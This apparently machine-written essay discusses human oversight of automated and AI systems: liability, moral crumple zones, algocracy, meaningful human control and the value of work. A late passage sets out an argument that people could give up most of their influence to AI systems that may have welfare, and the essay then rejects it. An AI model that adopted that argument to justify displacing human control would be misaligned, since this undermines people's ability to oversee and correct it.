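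An obvious objection is that somebody chose to install the lifts, knowing that they would make mistakes. The law could make that choice expensive through strict liability. Suppose an AI running a town's waterworks adds too much chlorine, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and 50 people fall ill. Under strict liability, the owner would have to compensate them even if the owner had not been careless. If the owner could not pay, insurance or taxes could cover the cost, as they already do for many accidents that are nobody's fault.

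The people who fell ill may want more than money, such as an explanation or an apology from someone who could have acted differently. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. The owner may also treat compensation as an ordinary cost. If a known fault costs €10 million a year in compensation and €300 million to repair, leaving it alone may be cheaper.

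A manager who knows about a fault and leaves it alone has control, so a court can punish that manager without any new theory of responsibility. Strict liability closes the gap in compensation. The remaining problem is harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Having someone to blame is a poor reason to keep people in operations. If human operators caused 100 deaths a year, 60 through somebody's fault, and machines caused 20, none through anyone's fault, hardly anyone would accept 80 extra deaths so that 60 families had a person to blame. Accountability does require identifiable people who test and approve the machine, decide what risks it may take, and can withdraw it, but they don't need to operate it.

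### An operator who takes the blame

Keeping an operator on duty so that there is someone to blame may be worse than having nobody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 is one of Elish's main examples. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had ignored a recurring fault and cut corners on testing valves. But within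 two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car, was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. This is a weaker example than Three Mile Island, because a driver who was watching the road might have prevented the death, and investigators found that this one had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

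Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by then. Elish doesn't oppose automation, which has made flying much safer.

Elish's argument implies that companies should either give an operator enough time, information and authority to make a difference, or remove the job and accept responsibility themselves. If the machine does better alone, the second option is fairer to the operator and safer for the public.

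### Decisions about life and freedom

Another way to fill the responsibility gap would be to make an AI system a legal person, with its own money and insurance. Pope Leo XIV rejected this idea in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, saying that it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*). Companies are already legal persons and can be faceless too, but they have directors whom a court can question and punish, while an AI that answered only for itself would have no such person.

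According to Arab News, Leo said in the same speech that people must always oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and that their oversight must be "effective, informed and responsible". He gives a reason in his encyclical of May 2026, writing in an extract published as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* that AI has no moral conscience and does not bear responsibility for consequences. People who do not share his religion could accept a version of this argument: whoever sends someone to prison should understand what prison is and be answerable for the decision.

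A conscientious human judge may make more mistakes than an AI. Suppose 1,000 innocent people stand trial each year, and human judges would convict 30 of them while an AI would convict 10. Keeping the human judges would convict 20 more innocent people each year, and it would be hard to explain to them why having a judge with a conscience justified that.

A court could avoid this by convicting only when the judge and the AI agree. At most 10 of the innocent defendants would then go to prison, and a person would still be responsible for every conviction. More guilty people would go free, but many legal systems already accept that trade-off to protect the innocent. Among the arguments considered here, this is the clearest case for keeping a person in individual decisions, and it works because the state can always decline to punish. When a car is about to hit a child, there is no time for a second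 opinion, so people have to oversee its braking in advance, by testing it and setting its limits.

Leo's demand for informed oversight is hard to meet even then, because the people who design AI have only a limited understanding of how it works, according to the same extract. He seems to look mainly to institutions for a solution. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he wants independent oversight, ways to challenge decisions about AI, and remedies for those it harms.

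### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) defines algocracy as government through algorithms that limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. This can happen even if nobody loses an election or a job. Danaher argues that a state may force people to obey only if they can understand how it makes decisions and take part in making them. Growing reliance on complex software makes both harder, so he concludes that it threatens the state's legitimacy even if the software's decisions are good.

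Good decisions still matter on this view. A court would not be legitimate if it reached accurate verdicts but tortured witnesses, or if it treated everyone with respect but its verdicts were terrible. Danaher also recognises that algorithms have moral advantages. They can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. Danaher therefore does not recommend simply getting rid of them.

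Danaher uses Amazon warehouses to illustrate the problem. Software there puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know why the warehouse works this way, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher thinks this general understanding is not enough when the state uses force. In his view, people under investigation by a tax agency should be able to examine the factors its software uses, though they need not understand every detail.

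The best objection is that people already obey experts whose reasoning they cannot understand. Few citizens could explain how a central bank chooses an interest rate. Danaher replies that this deference is a compromise we should probably move past if we can, and that algorithms may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

Citizens accept central bank decisions they cannot follow partly because elected politicians choose the goal and independent experts can check the decisions. In the United Kingdom, the elected government sets the inflation target and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate. The Bank of England publishes how each member voted, and its governor must write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Most people never read any of this, but economists outside the bank do, and many of them publicly disagree with the bank.

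An AI could set interest rates on the same terms as central bankers if outsiders could examine its reasons as thoroughly. AI systems have become much better at explaining their decisions in plain language since Danaher wrote, but a convincing explanation may not describe what produced the decision. Even a full explanation would not be enough if people had no way to act on it. Robodebt followed a rule that anyone could understand, and its victims still struggled to get their debts corrected.

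Personal AI advisers may not solve the problem either. Danaher points to chess teams that combined people and computers, where strong human players could be a handicap because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. A citizen with an AI lawyer might win more appeals by doing whatever it advised, without understanding the law any better.

Danaher's argument applies to decisions that a state forces on people, such as a tax demand or a prison sentence. Passengers can freely ride a train without understanding its braking software. The argument therefore supports elected legislatures, published reasons and working appeals, but not putting drivers back on a city's metro.

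### Control of a car with no driver

Meaningful human control began as a standard for autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to kill, but few could say exactly what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, and suggest these conditions could also apply to driverless cars.

Tracking means that the system responds to both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. Take a driverless taxi that approaches a stopped school bus. The law requires it to wait because children may be crossing. Even a taxi with a good record may not be responding to this reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The taxi might likewise have learned to stop for anything large and yellow, and it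 would do well until it met a school bus of another colour. To track the reason, it would have to stop for that bus too, and drive past an empty yellow one parked at a depot. The reasons that count here are mainly those behind the traffic laws, not those of a passenger who is late for work.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the car understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it. Suppose an engineer knows that the taxi sometimes misses school buses in heavy rain, but assumes the remote assistants are responsible for such cases. The assistants' manager accepts that responsibility, but believes the software copes well with rain. Neither person meets both parts of the condition, so the taxi is not under meaningful human control.

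A person in the driver's seat would not solve this if they had also been misinformed about the rain. Telling the manager or keeping the taxi off the road in bad weather would help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for cars that cannot safely share a road with pedestrians. Having someone at the wheel is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control of a car.

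The standard leaves open, among other things, how reliably a system must respond and whose reasons matter most. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that it also does not guarantee good goals. A dictator's railway could meet both conditions if it did what the dictator wanted and its chief engineer understood it and accepted responsibility for it. The passengers would still have no say in where it ran. Meaningful human control ensures that someone is answerable, but it does not ensure that the public can choose the goals.

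### Useful work and games

None of these arguments depends on whether people enjoy running things. Danaher's later book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that paid work is bad for most people who do it and that we should welcome its end. In the future Danaher prefers, people devote themselves to games and other pursuits they value for their own sake. They could still develop skills and achieve difficult things, but nobody's safety or income would depend on the result.

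Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which technology can do almost everything better than people can. Jobs and many hobbies would then lose their practical point. No one would need to exercise for fitness, for example, if a pill worked just as well. Bostrom thinks life could still be good, because people could have pleasure, rich experiences and absorbing activities, and could set purposes for themselves and one another. Chess gives this view some support, since people still study the game and care who wins even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

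Other philosophers think games leave something out. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four goods that people get from work besides pay: excellence, community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society. A chess club can offer the first three. Whether it can offer the fourth is much less clear, because a chess opponent does not need another game the way a patient needs a nurse's care. If being useful to others is part of a good life, a life of games would lack that part, even if it were very enjoyable.

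This seems right, but it does not justify keeping people in work that machines do better. If a railway employed a driver even though its trains would be safer without one, passengers would face slightly more risk just so that the driver could have a job. A driver who knew this could hardly take pride in being useful.

People could still be useful wherever others specifically want a person. Someone who is dying may want a friend in the room, and no machine can be that friend. Citizens may want to decide together what their town should build, and a better plan from an AI would not give them that. The value of contributing is therefore a reason to protect personal relationships and shared decisions about goals, but it justifies keeping people in operations only while they improve the results.

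Skill and understanding would be easier to keep, since people can develop them without a job. An amateur can learn to navigate by the stars or study how a power grid works. Many people would probably not bother if nothing depended on it, but the same is true of much of what they learn at school and then forget.

### The price of keeping people in

In a country with 20 million drivers and 1,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars that prevented 80% of the deaths would save 800 lives a year. Waymo's safety record makes a large reduction plausible, though its cars' effect on deaths is not yet known. If the country banned driverless cars because driving is a valuable skill, the ban would lead to one extra death per driver every 25,000 years. Many drivers might accept that for the pleasure of driving, but some of the dead would be children and pedestrians, who would get nothing in return. People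 who love driving could still do it on a closed track.

Much of the work in critical systems is also dull. Someone who watches a screen all night for a fault that almost never occurs is not obviously developing a skill or living more fully. Philosophers mostly have interesting jobs, so they can easily overestimate what other people would miss. Losing the pay would matter, but a society that saved money by automating the job could afford to support the people who used to do it.

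A more radical argument is that the world could be better if people lost most of their influence. On an impartial view, everyone's welfare counts equally, whatever they are made of. If AI systems can have welfare, they might eventually outnumber people and have better lives. People need not suffer as AI gains power, because trade can benefit both sides and the law could protect human property, much as it protects retired people's property today. On this view, wanting people to stay in charge forever is like refusing to let grown children run their own lives.

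The argument depends on at least two uncertain claims. The first is that AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. Leo denies that they feel joy or pain, and nobody has a reliable test for this. If he is right, giving AI systems most of the world's resources would benefit only the people who received a share of the results. The second is that the law would continue to protect people after they had lost the power to enforce it. The law protects retired people, but they still have workers to make and enforce it for them. Chimpanzees could not have protected their forests by agreeing on property rights with humans.

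An impartial view also doesn't require people to give up control now. If AI systems turned out to have welfare, people could take it into account, give them legal protection and share some decisions with them. Handing over control before knowing this would be reckless, because people might be unable to take it back if the systems turned out to feel nothing.

### Choosing goals for a system that nobody runs

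Most of these arguments favour keeping people in charge of goals while machines handle operations, but the two may be hard to separate. Suppose a city council asks whether its automatic railway could run more night trains without wearing out the track. If only the railway's AI can answer, the council can choose among the options the AI offers but may never learn of others. A second AI could check the answer, though it might miss the same things as the first.

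Engineers who had worked on the railway would be better able to notice that a plan assumed the current timetable, or that a cheaper repair would make the extra trains possible. They would be worth employing even if they did not make the trains safer, because their job would be to tell the council what it could ask for and to help it change supplier if the answers it got stopped making sense. A city could afford a dozen of these engineers even if it employed no drivers, and they could keep in practice on empty trains at night.
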